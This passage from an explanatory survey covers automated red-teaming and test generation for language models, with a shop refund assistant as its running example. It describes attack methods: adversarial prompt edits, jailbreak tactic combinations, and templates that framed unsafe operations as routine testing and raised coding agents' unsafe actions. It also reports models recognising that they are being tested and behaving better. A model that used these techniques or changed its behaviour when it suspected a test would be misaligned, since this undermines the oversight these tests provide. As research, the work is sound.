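5. The training procedure adjusts the editing program to raise that score, and applies a penalty of max(0, ‖μ‖ − ε), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the noise.

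With a budget of 0.5, noise of length 0.4 has no penalty and noise of length 0.7 has a penalty of 0.2. The penalty discourages large edits without ruling them out. It applies before vec2text rebuilds the sentence, so the final wording can change further.

The seed prompts came from the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written in 2022 and from a set of harmless instructions. Nöther and colleagues compared DART with the unedited prompts, with a paraphrasing model trained to provoke toxic replies, and with an uncensored language model that simply received an instruction to rewrite the prompt, sometimes with three successful examples. The extended version of the paper gives these results for Vicuna, using the crowdworkers' attacks:

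| Method | Toxic replies | Average similarity to the seed | Toxic replies that still related to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited prompts | 1.58% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trained paraphraser (minimum similarity 0.5) | 1.07% | 0.69 | 78% |
| Rewriting model, no examples | 1.71% | 0.69 | 69% |
| Rewriting model, three examples | 1.98% | 0.40 | 77% |
| DART, ε = 0.1 | 2.49% | 0.86 | 98% |
| DART, ε = 0.5 | 3.88% | 0.74 | 82% |
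| DART, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 0.48 | 53% |

At similar distances, DART found more failures than the other methods, although the numbers are small. The trained paraphraser did worse than leaving the prompts alone. Raising the budget to 2 made a far larger difference, but nearly half the toxic replies then had nothing to do with the original question. Multiplying the share of prompts that led to toxic replies by the share of those replies that were on topic suggests that about 23% of prompts led to toxic, on-topic replies, compared with about 3% at a budget of 0.5. A tester willing to discard off-topic cases may therefore do better with a higher budget. Llama 2, a more cautious model, gave toxic replies to only 3.39% of the attacks even at a budget of 2.

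The figures for staying on topic are probably too high. Nöther and colleagues checked whether the model's reply related to the seed prompt, so an edited prompt that no longer made sense could still count as on topic. Most of the successful prompts contained typing errors, grammatical mistakes or stray words. In one example, a request for a café's slogan became a confused prompt about cafés run out of tea, spas or blood, and Vicuna mentioned blood in the slogan, which is hard to call a fault in the model.

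Distance limits work well for toxicity tests because the expected behaviour hardly ever changes. A chatbot shouldn't be abusive whatever the prompt, so the tester can accept almost any nearby edit and judge the response by the same standard. Under the refund rule, however, nearly identical messages can need opposite answers, as the 13-day and 31-day requests did. A distance limit controls only the size of an edit, so the tester still has to work out whether the edit changes the correct answer.

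### Which operator works best depends on the task

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) compared five general operators on reasoning, instruction-following and tool-use tasks. The operators rephrase the prompt, add a misleading detail, add a conflicting requirement, ask the model to play an adversarial role, or wrap the prompt in a known style of attack. A language model applied the edits to 45 seed prompts, 15 for each kind of task, and had up to five attempts at each prompt. Three models judged the replies, one of which was also the main model applying the edits.

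The misleading detail worked every time on reasoning and tool use, with an average score of 1.00, but scored 0.33 on following instructions, where rephrasing most often caused the final failure. Following instructions also took more attempts, with an average of 2.4 compared with 1.1 for the other tasks. If the pattern holds, a tester who ranks operators by overall success will pick the wrong one for some tasks. The shop's assistant does all three kinds of task because it has to compare dates, follow the shop's policy and call the payment system.

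The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one person's study of 45 prompts, and the target, Llama 3.1 8B, was deliberately weak, so every prompt eventually produced a failure. The counts of successful operators add up to 30, not 45. They also include no instruction-following failure caused by a misleading detail, which seems inconsistent with the score of 0.33. No second person checked the statements of expected behaviour. One seed requires both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation, so people could reasonably disagree about what a good answer looks like.

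The operator that adds a conflicting requirement has a more basic problem, because Khandelwal fixes the expected behaviour when writing the seed and describes no step for revising it after an edit. If a prompt asks for three sentences and the operator adds a demand for five, a five-sentence answer breaks the original rule even though the user has now asked for it. The operator lacks the fourth part of the definition, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the test rather than the model.

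### What general operators miss

Rephrasing, typing errors and misleading details work on almost any prompt, so they are easy to reuse. They are good at showing that an answer depends on something irrelevant, but they can't show that the assistant has the 30-day limit wrong, because they are meant to leave the facts unchanged. For example, the word-substitution operator that Moshood and colleagues used skips names, numbers and negations, which is sensible for an edit that should preserve a request but means it will never change a return from day 30 to day 31.

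Finding that kind of fault takes domain operators, which change facts that matter under a particular rule. For the refund assistant, one operator might move the date across the limit, another might replace the receipt with a bank statement, and a third might change an opened box into a sealed box inside an opened shipping carton. Gardner and colleagues consider it very hard to automate edits that change the right answer, because in most tasks a program making such edits would already have to be able to do the task. The date limit is an exception, since a few lines of code can count the days. For the bank statement, a manager would have to decide whether it counts as a receipt before the tester could use that operator.

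Domain operators also make the results easier to act on. In the reading test about numbers, Gardner and colleagues recorded what each edit changed. The model scored 67.5 on questions with an extra reasoning step and 47.3 on questions where they had changed the order of events, for example by swapping two dates. A developer who sees only the overall score of 54.2 wouldn't know to look at dates. Similarly, the shop could report separate failure rates for lateness, opened boxes and missing receipts.

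### Where edits go wrong

An edit can change a prompt's meaning unintentionally. One operator in the study by Moshood and colleagues deletes an adjective or adverb, which is usually harmless. But deleting "unopened" from "I'd like to return these unopened headphones" removes a fact the shop needs, so the assistant should now ask whether they have been opened. The tester can prevent such changes by listing words that the operator must leave alone, or catch them by comparing the facts in the two messages afterwards.

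Domain operators are more likely to produce impossible facts, because one fact often appears in several places. A purchase date, for example, may be in both the customer's message and the receipt. Some contradictions are harder to spot, such as a customer who describes a sealed box and then says how the headphones sounded. An edit to one fact should therefore update everything that follows from it, including the records the assistant can look up.

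The most common problem with automatic rewording is unnatural text. Moshood and colleagues filtered their edited prompts for grammar, fluency and similarity of meaning, but when they then read a sample of 150, only 99 were clear enough to meet their standard. Garbled messages can still be useful tests, since real customers make typing errors and a fraudster will send whatever works. If the assistant pays out on a message that nobody can understand, the shop has found a fault, but it may not be the one the operator was designed to test.

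## Constructing new cases from templates and specifications

An operator edits an existing case, but a shop that has just launched its refund assistant may have no complaints on file and no saved chats, so its tester has to construct the first cases. The constructor in Rissland and Soloway's program did this by filling the gaps in stored outlines. Testers of language models also do this, and they can give a model a written specification and have it write the cases.

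### Filling slots

The simplest template is a message with slots to fill, such as "I bought [product] from you [number] days ago. [State of the box.] [Proof of purchase.] Can I have my money back?" A tester for the shop might list five values for each slot.

| Slot | Values |
|---|---|
| Product | headphones, kettle, lamp, toaster, keyboard |
| Days since purchase | 1, 12, 30, 31, 60 |
| Box | sealed; sealed inside an opened shipping carton; small tear in the wrapping; opened but unused; opened and used |
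| Proof of purchase | paper receipt, emailed receipt, bank statement, another shop's receipt, lost receipt |

These lists give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 different messages. The tester has chosen values that an assistant might get wrong, such as days 30 and 31 or a sealed box inside an opened carton. Suppose the managers have ruled that a package with a small tear still counts as unopened, and that an emailed receipt counts as a receipt but a bank statement doesn't.

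A program can now work out the expected behaviour from the slots, without reading the message:

refund if days ≤ 30, and the box is one of the first three, and the proof is one of the first two

Otherwise the assistant should refuse and cite a condition the customer doesn't meet. The rule produces 90 refunds and 535 refusals. The main advantage of construction is that a case gets its verdict from the same facts as its text, whereas a retrieved case often comes without a verdict and an edit can make a seed case's verdict wrong. If the shop extends the return period to 45 days over Christmas, the tester changes one number and the program switches 30 of the 625 verdicts from refusal to refund. The program can also write the purchase date into the shop's records so the message and the records agree.

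A mistake in the program affects many cases at once, though. If the tester typed "fewer than 30 days", the program would label all 30 of the refunds due on day 30 as refusals, and an assistant that followed the real policy would fail those cases.

### Covering every pair with 25 cases

Running 625 cases five times each produces 3,125 replies. Pairwise coverage needs fewer cases because it only requires each pair of values from different slots to appear together at least once.

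Two slots with five values each have 25 pairs of values between them, and a case can contain only one of those pairs, so the tester needs at least 25 cases. In this example, 25 are enough. The tester numbers the values in each slot from 0 to 4 and makes one case for every combination of a day, *a*, and a box, *b*. In each case, the proof is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 5, and the product is the remainder when *a* + 2*b* is divided by 5. Any two of the four numbers determine the other two, so each of the 150 pairs occurs exactly once.

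| Day | Sealed | Sealed in opened carton | Small tear | Opened, unused | Opened, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper, headphones | email, lamp | bank, keyboard | other shop, kettle | lost, toaster |
| 12 | email, kettle | bank, toaster | other shop, headphones | lost, lamp | paper, keyboard |
| 30 | bank, lamp | other shop, keyboard | lost, kettle | paper, toaster | email, headphones |
| 31 | other shop, toaster | lost, headphones | paper, lamp | email, keyboard | bank, kettle |
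| 60 | lost, keyboard | paper, kettle | email, toaster | bank, headphones | other shop, lamp |

Only three of these customers should get a refund, two on day 1 and one on day 12. Everyone who writes on day 30 either opened the box or has the wrong proof. An assistant that wrongly stopped giving refunds after day 29 would therefore make the right decision in all 25 cases. To expose the fault, the tester needs a message that combines day 30, an unopened box and a valid receipt. Pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of three values will appear.

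The four slots have 500 combinations of three values, and the 25 cases contain 100 of them, so a fault that needs one particular combination of three has a one in five chance of being exposed. Covering all 500 takes 125 cases, which the tester can make by choosing the day, box and proof freely and letting their sum determine the product. That set has 18 refunds, six of them on day 30. A remedy that needs fewer cases is to keep the 25 and add a few in which the customer meets two conditions while the third varies.

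Software testers use pairwise sets because they assume that most faults depend on only one or two settings. This assumption may hold less well for language models, since some of their more unusual failures depend on a combination of topic, language and format.

### Functional tests from templates

Two years before XSTest, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues used templates on a larger scale in *HateCheck* (2021), a set of tests for programs that detect hate speech. They followed CheckList's idea of testing one ability at a time. They defined 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Eighteen used hateful messages, and 11 used harmless ones that a program might confuse with them, such as a message that quotes an insult to condemn it.

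Many of the templates had a slot for the group under attack, filled in turn with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Sentences from the same template differed only in the group named, so a program that caught one and missed another was treating the groups differently.

Each message's template determined its correct label, but Röttger and colleagues still had five people check each of the 3,901 messages. For 22 messages, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. They removed those 22 and every other message from the same templates, 173 in all, which left 3,728. The shop's tester should do the same, because one disputed sentence about a torn box casts doubt on every case built from the same template.

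Two academic models and Perspective, a commercial filter from Google, wrongly flagged most of the messages that condemned hate speech. But template sentences are short and tidy, so a program that classifies them all correctly may still fail on real posts.

### Having a model write the prompts

All 625 of the shop's messages end with the same question, so an assistant might handle that wording perfectly but fail when a customer describes her nephew's birthday for three paragraphs before mentioning the lost receipt. A language model can write each message differently from the same specification.

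An early method of this kind came from Google in 2023. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, imagined a product that writes English text for users around the world, and wanted prompts to test whether it would help with dangerous or illegal activities. AART, which stands for AI-assisted red teaming, has four steps:

1. The developers choose the dimensions that matter, and a language model lists values for each. In the demonstration, they asked it for 100 kinds of harmful or illegal activity, 100 formats such as poems or Wikipedia articles, and the world's regions as the United Nations defines them.
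2. The developers remove values they don't need and decide how many prompts to make for each of the rest.
3. The model receives an activity, a format and a region, writes a prompt that combines them, and explains how the prompt fits each one.
4. The developers use this information as labels to check which combinations the set covers.

Each prompt has three slots, as in a template, but the model writes the sentence around them. (The specification can still go wrong. One of the paper's sample instructions asks for every country with more than 5 billion Spanish speakers.)

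Radharapu and colleagues counted how often keywords for the three dimensions appeared in AART's prompts and in other collections. The figures are matches per 100 prompts.

| Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Activities | Formats | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 3,269 | 38.4 | 14.8 | 41.0 |
| The method of Perez and colleagues, adapted | 3,899 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 38,961 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

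The comparison favours AART because the keywords came from AART's own lists and nobody had asked the crowdworkers to mention Micronesia. It is still useful to a developer planning to reuse the crowdworkers' attacks, because it shows how little of this particular product those attacks would cover.

Keyword matching also undercounts, since a prompt that asks for "a poem" doesn't match the keyword "poems". When Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of the prompts, they judged 92.5% good enough to use. Almost all mentioned the intended activity (99.2%) and region (96.7%), but only 85.0% used one of the formats sensibly. The researchers had picked half of the 120 for containing keywords, so the percentages may not hold for the whole set.

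The model also overused certain regions and activities. Five regions made up 53.4% of all region mentions, and five activities made up 31.6% of activity mentions, including cockfighting. Thirteen formats appeared in only one prompt each. The model often ignored the format and opened with "how to get away with", so a model being tested could learn to refuse that phrase and do well on many of the tests.

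AART's labels identify only a prompt's subject, which is less information than the shop's slots provide. Radharapu and colleagues admit that they can't always tell a malicious prompt from an innocent one, such as a request for a poem about hate crimes in Polynesia. The poem could condemn the crimes, so a tester who expects a refusal every time will count some good answers as failures. Radharapu and colleagues also didn't measure how often any model failed on the prompts, and they give no figures for their claim that AART helped make several products safer.

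### Expanding a list of harms

A year later, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, criticised AART for its repetitive prompts and tried to get more variety by dividing the subject more finely. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

They started from ALERT, a taxonomy with six categories of harm and 32 subcategories. They thought it too coarse. For instance, it groups several distinct kinds of sexual content under "other". A language model split the subcategories into 320 narrower topics. A second model, without safety training, then wrote blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts on those topics. From each text, the first model extracted nine types of prompt, such as direct questions, role play and coding tasks, and rewrote them over several rounds to make them less alike.

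Working from articles gives the model details that nobody has to list in advance. An article about insurance fraud, for example, is likely to mention forged invoices and complicit doctors, and the model can then write prompts about these. The process produced about 51,000 prompts on some 1,500 topics.

Kumar and colleagues drew 500 prompts at random from each of six categories, ran all 3,000 on ten models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They report a 100% attack success rate for every model, counting a category as a success if at least one of its 500 prompts worked. A model with only a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, independently of the others, would have about a 96% chance of failing at least once in all six categories.

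The results for narrower topics show differences between the models that the 100% figure does not. Llama 3 8B failed on at least one prompt in 20.8% of the 279 topics tested, GPT-4o in 63.1% and Mistral 7B in 91.0%. These figures also depend on the number of attempts, which averaged about 11 per topic. If failures were spread evenly across the prompts, a failure rate of about 2% per prompt would be enough to produce Llama's 20.8%.

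To show variety, Kumar and colleagues plotted embeddings of their prompts and found well-separated clusters for the nine types. But they had asked for nine types, so one would expect separate clusters even if all the role-play prompts, for example, were nearly the same.

Splitting a taxonomy can't add a subject that it lacks. The model that wrote the 320 topics was given a category and subcategory each time, so every topic falls under one of ALERT's six headings. The articles can go slightly beyond those headings, but none is likely to cover a shop that refunds used kettles. The shop's tester would do better to start from the refund policy and split each condition into its doubtful cases.

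### Searching for categories of ordinary questions

AART and SAGE-RT start from a list of harms and write requests based on it. Many users will never make such requests, but a model can still give them bad answers. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary questions that lead a model to break a stated principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."

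A category is a short description like "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." It covers many possible questions, which makes it more useful than a single prompt that gets a bad answer. Exact wordings rarely recur, but if the model often fails on a category, the next person to ask something similar is likely to get a bad answer too. Suppose one message in 100,000 falls into a category and half of those get a bad reply. A service that handles 10 million messages a day would give 50 such replies daily, while a test set of 1,000 typical messages would almost certainly contain no messages from that category.

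The method uses four models besides the target:

- The category generator writes descriptions. Rahn and colleagues trained it on public collections of questions such as WildChat, so its categories resemble the mix that people really ask about.
- The query generator takes a category and writes realistic questions that belong to it.
- The reward model scores how badly each reply violates the principle.
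- The filter measures how openly a question asks for bad behaviour, so that the search doesn't simply find users who request sexist jokes.

The category's score combines the scores for many questions. Rahn and colleagues tried two algorithms to find high-scoring categories. One uses reinforcement learning to make the category generator more likely to write descriptions that score well. The training does not change the query generator, so the questions stay varied and natural.

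The other algorithm keeps a pool of the questions that have drawn the worst replies so far. A strong language model looks for attributes these questions share and combines them into a category. The algorithm then tests new questions from random categories and from broader versions of the current one, made by dropping some of its attributes. For example, if the current category were "in Chinese, about technology, as a list", the algorithm might try "in Chinese, about technology". It adds any question that draws a worse reply than those in the pool, then repeats the cycle.

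Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles from the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.1, and all date from 2025 or earlier. For comparison, they sampled categories at random from the natural mix, which is roughly what would happen if the developer released the model and waited. Both algorithms found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions, and the one with the pool usually found them faster.

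When asked to predict how technology would develop, one model replied that AI would come to rule humanity. When a traveller asked about the disadvantages of Paris, another warned of "aggressive migrants". A model that was asked for funny course names for women at a graduation party began with sexist ones, and others enthusiastically recommended contraband.

Some of these are debatable despite the filter. A request for funny courses "for women" invites stereotypes, even though it doesn't explicitly call for sexism, so a reader could reasonably blame the question as well as the model. The prediction about technology is harder to excuse.

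Pairwise coverage would probably miss the failure in that reply. Rahn and colleagues found that questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when the user wrote in Chinese and wanted a sequential list. A pairwise set would contain Chinese with lists, Chinese with technology, and technology with lists, but might never combine all three in one question. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such failures occur when a model is trained on separate batches of data and picks up accidental associations from them. This is plausible, but finding the categories doesn't test it.

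The reward model's scores determine which categories count as bad, both during the search and in the comparison with random sampling. A search for high scores will also find questions that the reward model scores wrongly, so someone has to read the replies before concluding that a category reveals a fault.

The shop could use categories such as "The customer writes in Spanish, is returning a gift and apologises a lot". But the query generator might then make up a purchase date, and the tester would no longer have a computed verdict. The tester would do better to keep the four slots for the facts and use the category only to set the language and tone. A second program could then check that each message still gives the right date, box and receipt.

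### Building conversations from a short description

Some faults appear only over several turns, as when a customer keeps pleading until the assistant gives in. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for such faults with a model called the auditor. The auditor reads a short instruction describing a situation, plays the user and invents the responses of any tools the target model calls. A judge then scores the conversation. The version described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 of these instructions.

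People write Petri's instructions, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) also generates the scenarios, starting from a description of the behaviour to be measured. It divides the work into four stages. The first model analyses the behaviour and how it might appear. The second invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target model. The third plays out the scenarios, and the fourth scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days.

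Anthropic integrated Petri and Bloom in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that the results would look independent of any AI developer. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the handover in May.

In the current version, according to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user writes the description in a file and sets the number of scenarios and variations. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 cases. One ready-made variation changes an unimportant detail such as the user's name, and another adds urgency or desperation. Users can also define their own, such as having the customer claim to be a manager. None of these should change whether someone qualifies for a refund, so they are outcome-preserving edits.

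To test whether Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly peppy. They compared each one with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, deliberate quirk, but the real faults in a developer's model will usually be weaker and rarer.

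The scenarios depend heavily on the model that invents them. When Gupta and colleagues had models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The results also depend on the model that plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed model scored only about one point higher for growing peppiness than the ordinary one, compared with about six points when other models played the user. Two testers with the same description can therefore reach different conclusions, so Gupta and colleagues ask people to publish their full settings with their results.

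A test suite can also be less varied than its size suggests. One of Bloom's settings controls the share of scenarios that are new rather than small changes to existing ones. With this setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten ideas in five versions each.

Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom suits subjective qualities such as flattery better than questions with an objectively correct answer, and that it can't guarantee that two cases differ by exactly one word. The shop should therefore use templates to test day 30 against day 31, and Bloom to test whether the assistant abandons the rule when a customer cries.

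### Scenarios that read as artificial

Constructed scenarios often look artificial. For example, a customer might be called John Smith and have the order number 12345, while a note in the file mentions that nobody ever checks the refund log. Anthropic found similar faults in Petri's conversations, including implausible users, tools that returned contradictory results and obvious traps. These faults matter partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer.

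Vague instructions were a common cause, because the auditor had to invent the missing details. Anthropic rewrote the instructions with more background and with specific, varied names and places. It also moved the opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and made them less obvious. A separate model checked each of the auditor's messages and returned any that seemed unrealistic for rewriting.

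On Claude models, the rewritten instructions alone led to a median relative reduction of 21.7% in how often the target model said it was being tested, and the realism check alone to one of 37.2%. Together they reduced it by 47.3%, so a model that had said this in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%.

The changes made the scores harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the conversations, it found that some had missed the opportunity among the mundane material. A lower score could then mean that the model never noticed the temptation. The shop would have the same problem if it buried the purchase date in a long email. If the assistant overlooked the date, the tester would learn something about how it reads but not whether it knows the 30-day limit.

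Some artificial features have to stay. A scenario that tests what a model does with unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may lead the model to treat the scenario as suspicious however well the auditor writes it.

### Cases with files, tools and a state to check

A full test case for an assistant that can issue refunds contains the customer's message, an order record, the tools for looking up orders and paying refunds, and a payment ledger. The expected behaviour can then refer to the ledger, which should show no payment after the headphones case. The values in the template's slots can fill in the order record and determine what the ledger should contain.

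The tester needs a fresh copy of all this for every run. If the assistant wrongly pays the customer for the headphones on the first run and the payment stays in the ledger, it may refuse on the second run because the customer already has the money. The tester would then record a pass even though the refusal had nothing to do with the opened box.

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) built cases this way for coding agents, which can run programs and change files on a user's computer. Each case has an unsafe operation as its goal, the files and settings that the operation needs, and a condition that a program can check afterwards, such as a particular change to a file. Each run uses a new sandbox, a sealed-off system where the agent can't do real damage. The goals came from an existing benchmark with 30 operations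 in each of 25 risky scenarios.

The checkable condition distinguishes an agent that refuses from one that carries out the operation and one that agrees but then fails to do it. A judge that read only the chat might count the last case as a dangerous success, although the agent was merely incompetent.

Ge and colleagues first asked for each operation directly. They then used a four-slot template that presents the same operation as part of routine software testing, and revised the prompt if the agent refused or failed. Across 12 combinations of agent software and model, the average share of operations the agents carried out rose from 44.4% to 73.6% when the case supplied code, and from 28.0% to 53.9% when it described the operation in words. On the code cases, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 79.7% to 96.7% with GPT-5.1, and Claude Code rose from 69.8% to 92.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

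The paper reports that agents refused 44.4% and 28.0% of direct requests, but these figures match the average success rates in its results. The average refusal rates are 33.8% and 52.3%. Unsafe actions still increase after this correction, but the "gap" the paper calculates between refusal and execution isn't meaningful.

The template also contributed less than the overall rise suggests. Ge and colleagues tested it without revision on one agent using GPT-4o. Refusals fell from 38.3% to 7.6%, but successful operations rose only from 60.4% to 61.1%. With revision, successful operations reached 93.7%. Most of the additional unsafe actions therefore came from the later attempts, in which the tester's program used the result of one run to write the next prompt.

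Bloom can also construct cases with tools. It generates one to five tools for each scenario, such as a database search, but the auditor makes up their outputs. An auditor simulating the shop's database could give a purchase date of 3 March in one reply and 5 March in another, and there would be no real record to check afterwards. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* replaces part of this simulation by auditing real coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in a sandbox with their own instructions and tools. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be to audit the shop's actual chat software, connected to a copy of its order database, with payments switched to a test account.

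## Deciding which case to try next

The shop's template produces 625 messages, and a few operators would turn those into thousands more. Each query (a message sent to the target model) costs money and produces a reply that a person or program has to judge. If the tester can afford 500 queries, each one used on a kind of case already known to expose faults leaves one fewer for kinds nobody has tried. A search policy is a rule for dividing the queries among the kinds of case.

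### Ranking by constraints met

The agenda-keeper in a 1980 example generation system ranked candidates by how many constraints they met and updated the ranking after each edit. A tester who has already described the case they want can use this policy to reach it without querying the model.

However, it doesn't use the target model's replies, so it can't predict which finished cases the model will get wrong. All 625 of the shop's messages meet the template's constraints, and they all tie in the ranking.

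### Favouring what has worked

Epsilon-greedy is about the simplest policy that learns from replies. It takes a list of options, such as operators, and a number ε between 0 and 1. Each round, it picks an option at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest failure rate so far. It then updates the chosen option's record.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the shop's tester has three operators. One adds a claim that a manager has approved the refund, one replaces the receipt with a bank statement, and one moves the return from day 30 to day 31. The assistant should refuse in every case, so a refund is a failure.

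| Round | Random number | Operator chosen | Assistant's decision | Manager's approval | Bank statement | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 1 | 0.63 | the best so far, manager's approval | refuses | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 2 | 0.12 | a random one, day 31 | refunds | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
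| 3 | 0.48 | the best so far, day 31 | refuses | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Without the random choice in round 2, the policy would never have selected the date again, because the other two operators already had recorded failures and their rates could never fall to zero.

The random choices ignore how much the tester already knows about each operator, so an operator with no failures in 200 tries is as likely to be chosen as one with no failures in two.

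Thompson sampling corrects this. For each option with *f* failures in *n* tries, it draws a number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), which is wide when *n* is small and narrow when *n* is large. It then tries the option with the highest draw. For an option with no failures in two tries, the draw has a 42% chance of being above 0.25. After 200 tries without a failure, the chance is practically zero.

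Zhang and colleagues use Thompson sampling in CART, their system at Microsoft, to choose which risk category to test. CART tests each of its 12 categories once before it starts sampling. In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 exposed no failures. Round 13 exposed a failure in which a model builds on an earlier falsehood. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories, compared with 17% under an even split.

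To keep those tests from repeating one another, CART gives the model that writes them short descriptions of the 12 latest tests and the five riskiest, and requires it to vary features such as the speaker, language and format. A pattern can still recur once the tests that used it are no longer among those described.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate what each component of CART contributes, so its advantage over replaying stored cases doesn't show how well the selection rule works. The budgets also weren't clearly equal, since one of the three pools held only 76 cases to replay while the adaptive system had 1,000 rounds.

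They did vary the models, in 49 runs against Kimi K2.6 that paired seven test writers with seven judges. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, an average of 57.8% of them exposed a failure. The other six writers averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Each pairing had only one run, but such a wide gap suggests that a tester should pick a good writer before refining the selection rule.

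### Why chasing success collapses

Suppose the tester sorts refund requests by the condition the customer fails and the way the customer asks, and that the assistant wrongly pays at these rates:

| | Plain request | Pleading | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late return | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Opened box | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| No receipt | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The tester has 90 queries. A policy that maximises the number of failures will send every remaining query to the best cell once it has found it. Sending all 90 queries to the cell for opened boxes with claimed authority produces about 36 failures, all of one kind. Sending ten queries to each cell produces only about 10 failures, but they come from four or five different cells on average.

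The collapse onto one cell is optimal if the tester's goal is to find as many failures as possible. Moving ten queries from the best cell to plain requests for late returns loses four expected failures and gains 0.2. Perez and colleagues saw the same collapse when their trained model kept generating questions about being invisible. More data won't add variety, because more accurate estimates of the failure rates make the policy stay in the best cell more consistently, so the tester has to change the goal.

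### Predicting the result from similar cases

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, as described so far, keep a separate record for each option. This doesn't work for a pool of a million messages, most of which the tester will never send even once. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, predicted the results for untried messages from those of similar ones. Their method works like this:

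1. Send a random sample from the pool to the target model and have a classifier score each reply from −1 to 1, where anything above 0 counts as offensive.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untried message a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. Messages with embeddings close to those already tried get more certain predictions.
3. Calculate each message's expected improvement, the average amount by which its score should beat a reference value, counting shortfalls as zero.
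4. Send a batch of messages with high expected improvement, chosen to differ from one another, and return to step 2 with the new results.

If we ignore diversity, the reference value is 0 once the search has found a failure. Suppose one message has a predicted score of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The second has the worse predicted score, but its expected improvement is 0.096, compared with 0.004 for the first, because little is known about messages like it.

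Before comparing messages, the method penalizes those that share word sequences with failures it has already found. The penalty grows if the collection becomes too repetitive.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, with 20,000 queries for each policy. The table shows the percentage of those queries that drew an offensive reply.

| Pool | Random choice | Bayesian choice | Most offensive inputs first | Bayesian choice that also uses input offensiveness |
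|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 (conversations) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The Bayesian method easily beat random choice. But on three of the five pools, simply sending the rudest messages first, without any learning, beat the version of the method that had no information about how rude each message was. A tester should try a simple ranking by some known sign of trouble before building anything more elaborate.

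Letting the method replace a few words in the messages it chose produced a larger gain, raising the rate on the Bloom pool from 10.3% to 39.1%. The few-shot method of Perez and colleagues reached at most 7.4%, even though it also used the chatbot's replies to the whole pool of a million messages. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive inputs, the version with edits still reached 15.6% on that pool, while the best competing method reached 5.4%.

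Lee and colleagues warn that the classifier can mistake harmless replies for offensive ones, which then steers the search toward more replies like them. In the shop's case, the search would also be unlikely to try both the day 31 and day 13 messages, because their embeddings are so similar.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from Capital One, applies a similar idea to the requests and tactics from *WildTeaming at Scale*. With 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, one request and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways. *WildTeaming at Scale* chose combinations at random, while the Capital One system chooses them with a neural network small enough to retrain after every attempt.

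In each trial, the program picks 500 random combinations and gives the network their embeddings. For each one, the network predicts the chance of success and how uncertain that prediction is, and the program draws a score from the resulting bell curve. This is Thompson sampling again, except that the result for one combination also changes the predictions for similar ones. An attacker model writes a prompt from the combination with the highest score, the target replies, a judge gives a verdict, and the program updates the network's 2,201 weights. The program doesn't reuse a combination that has succeeded.

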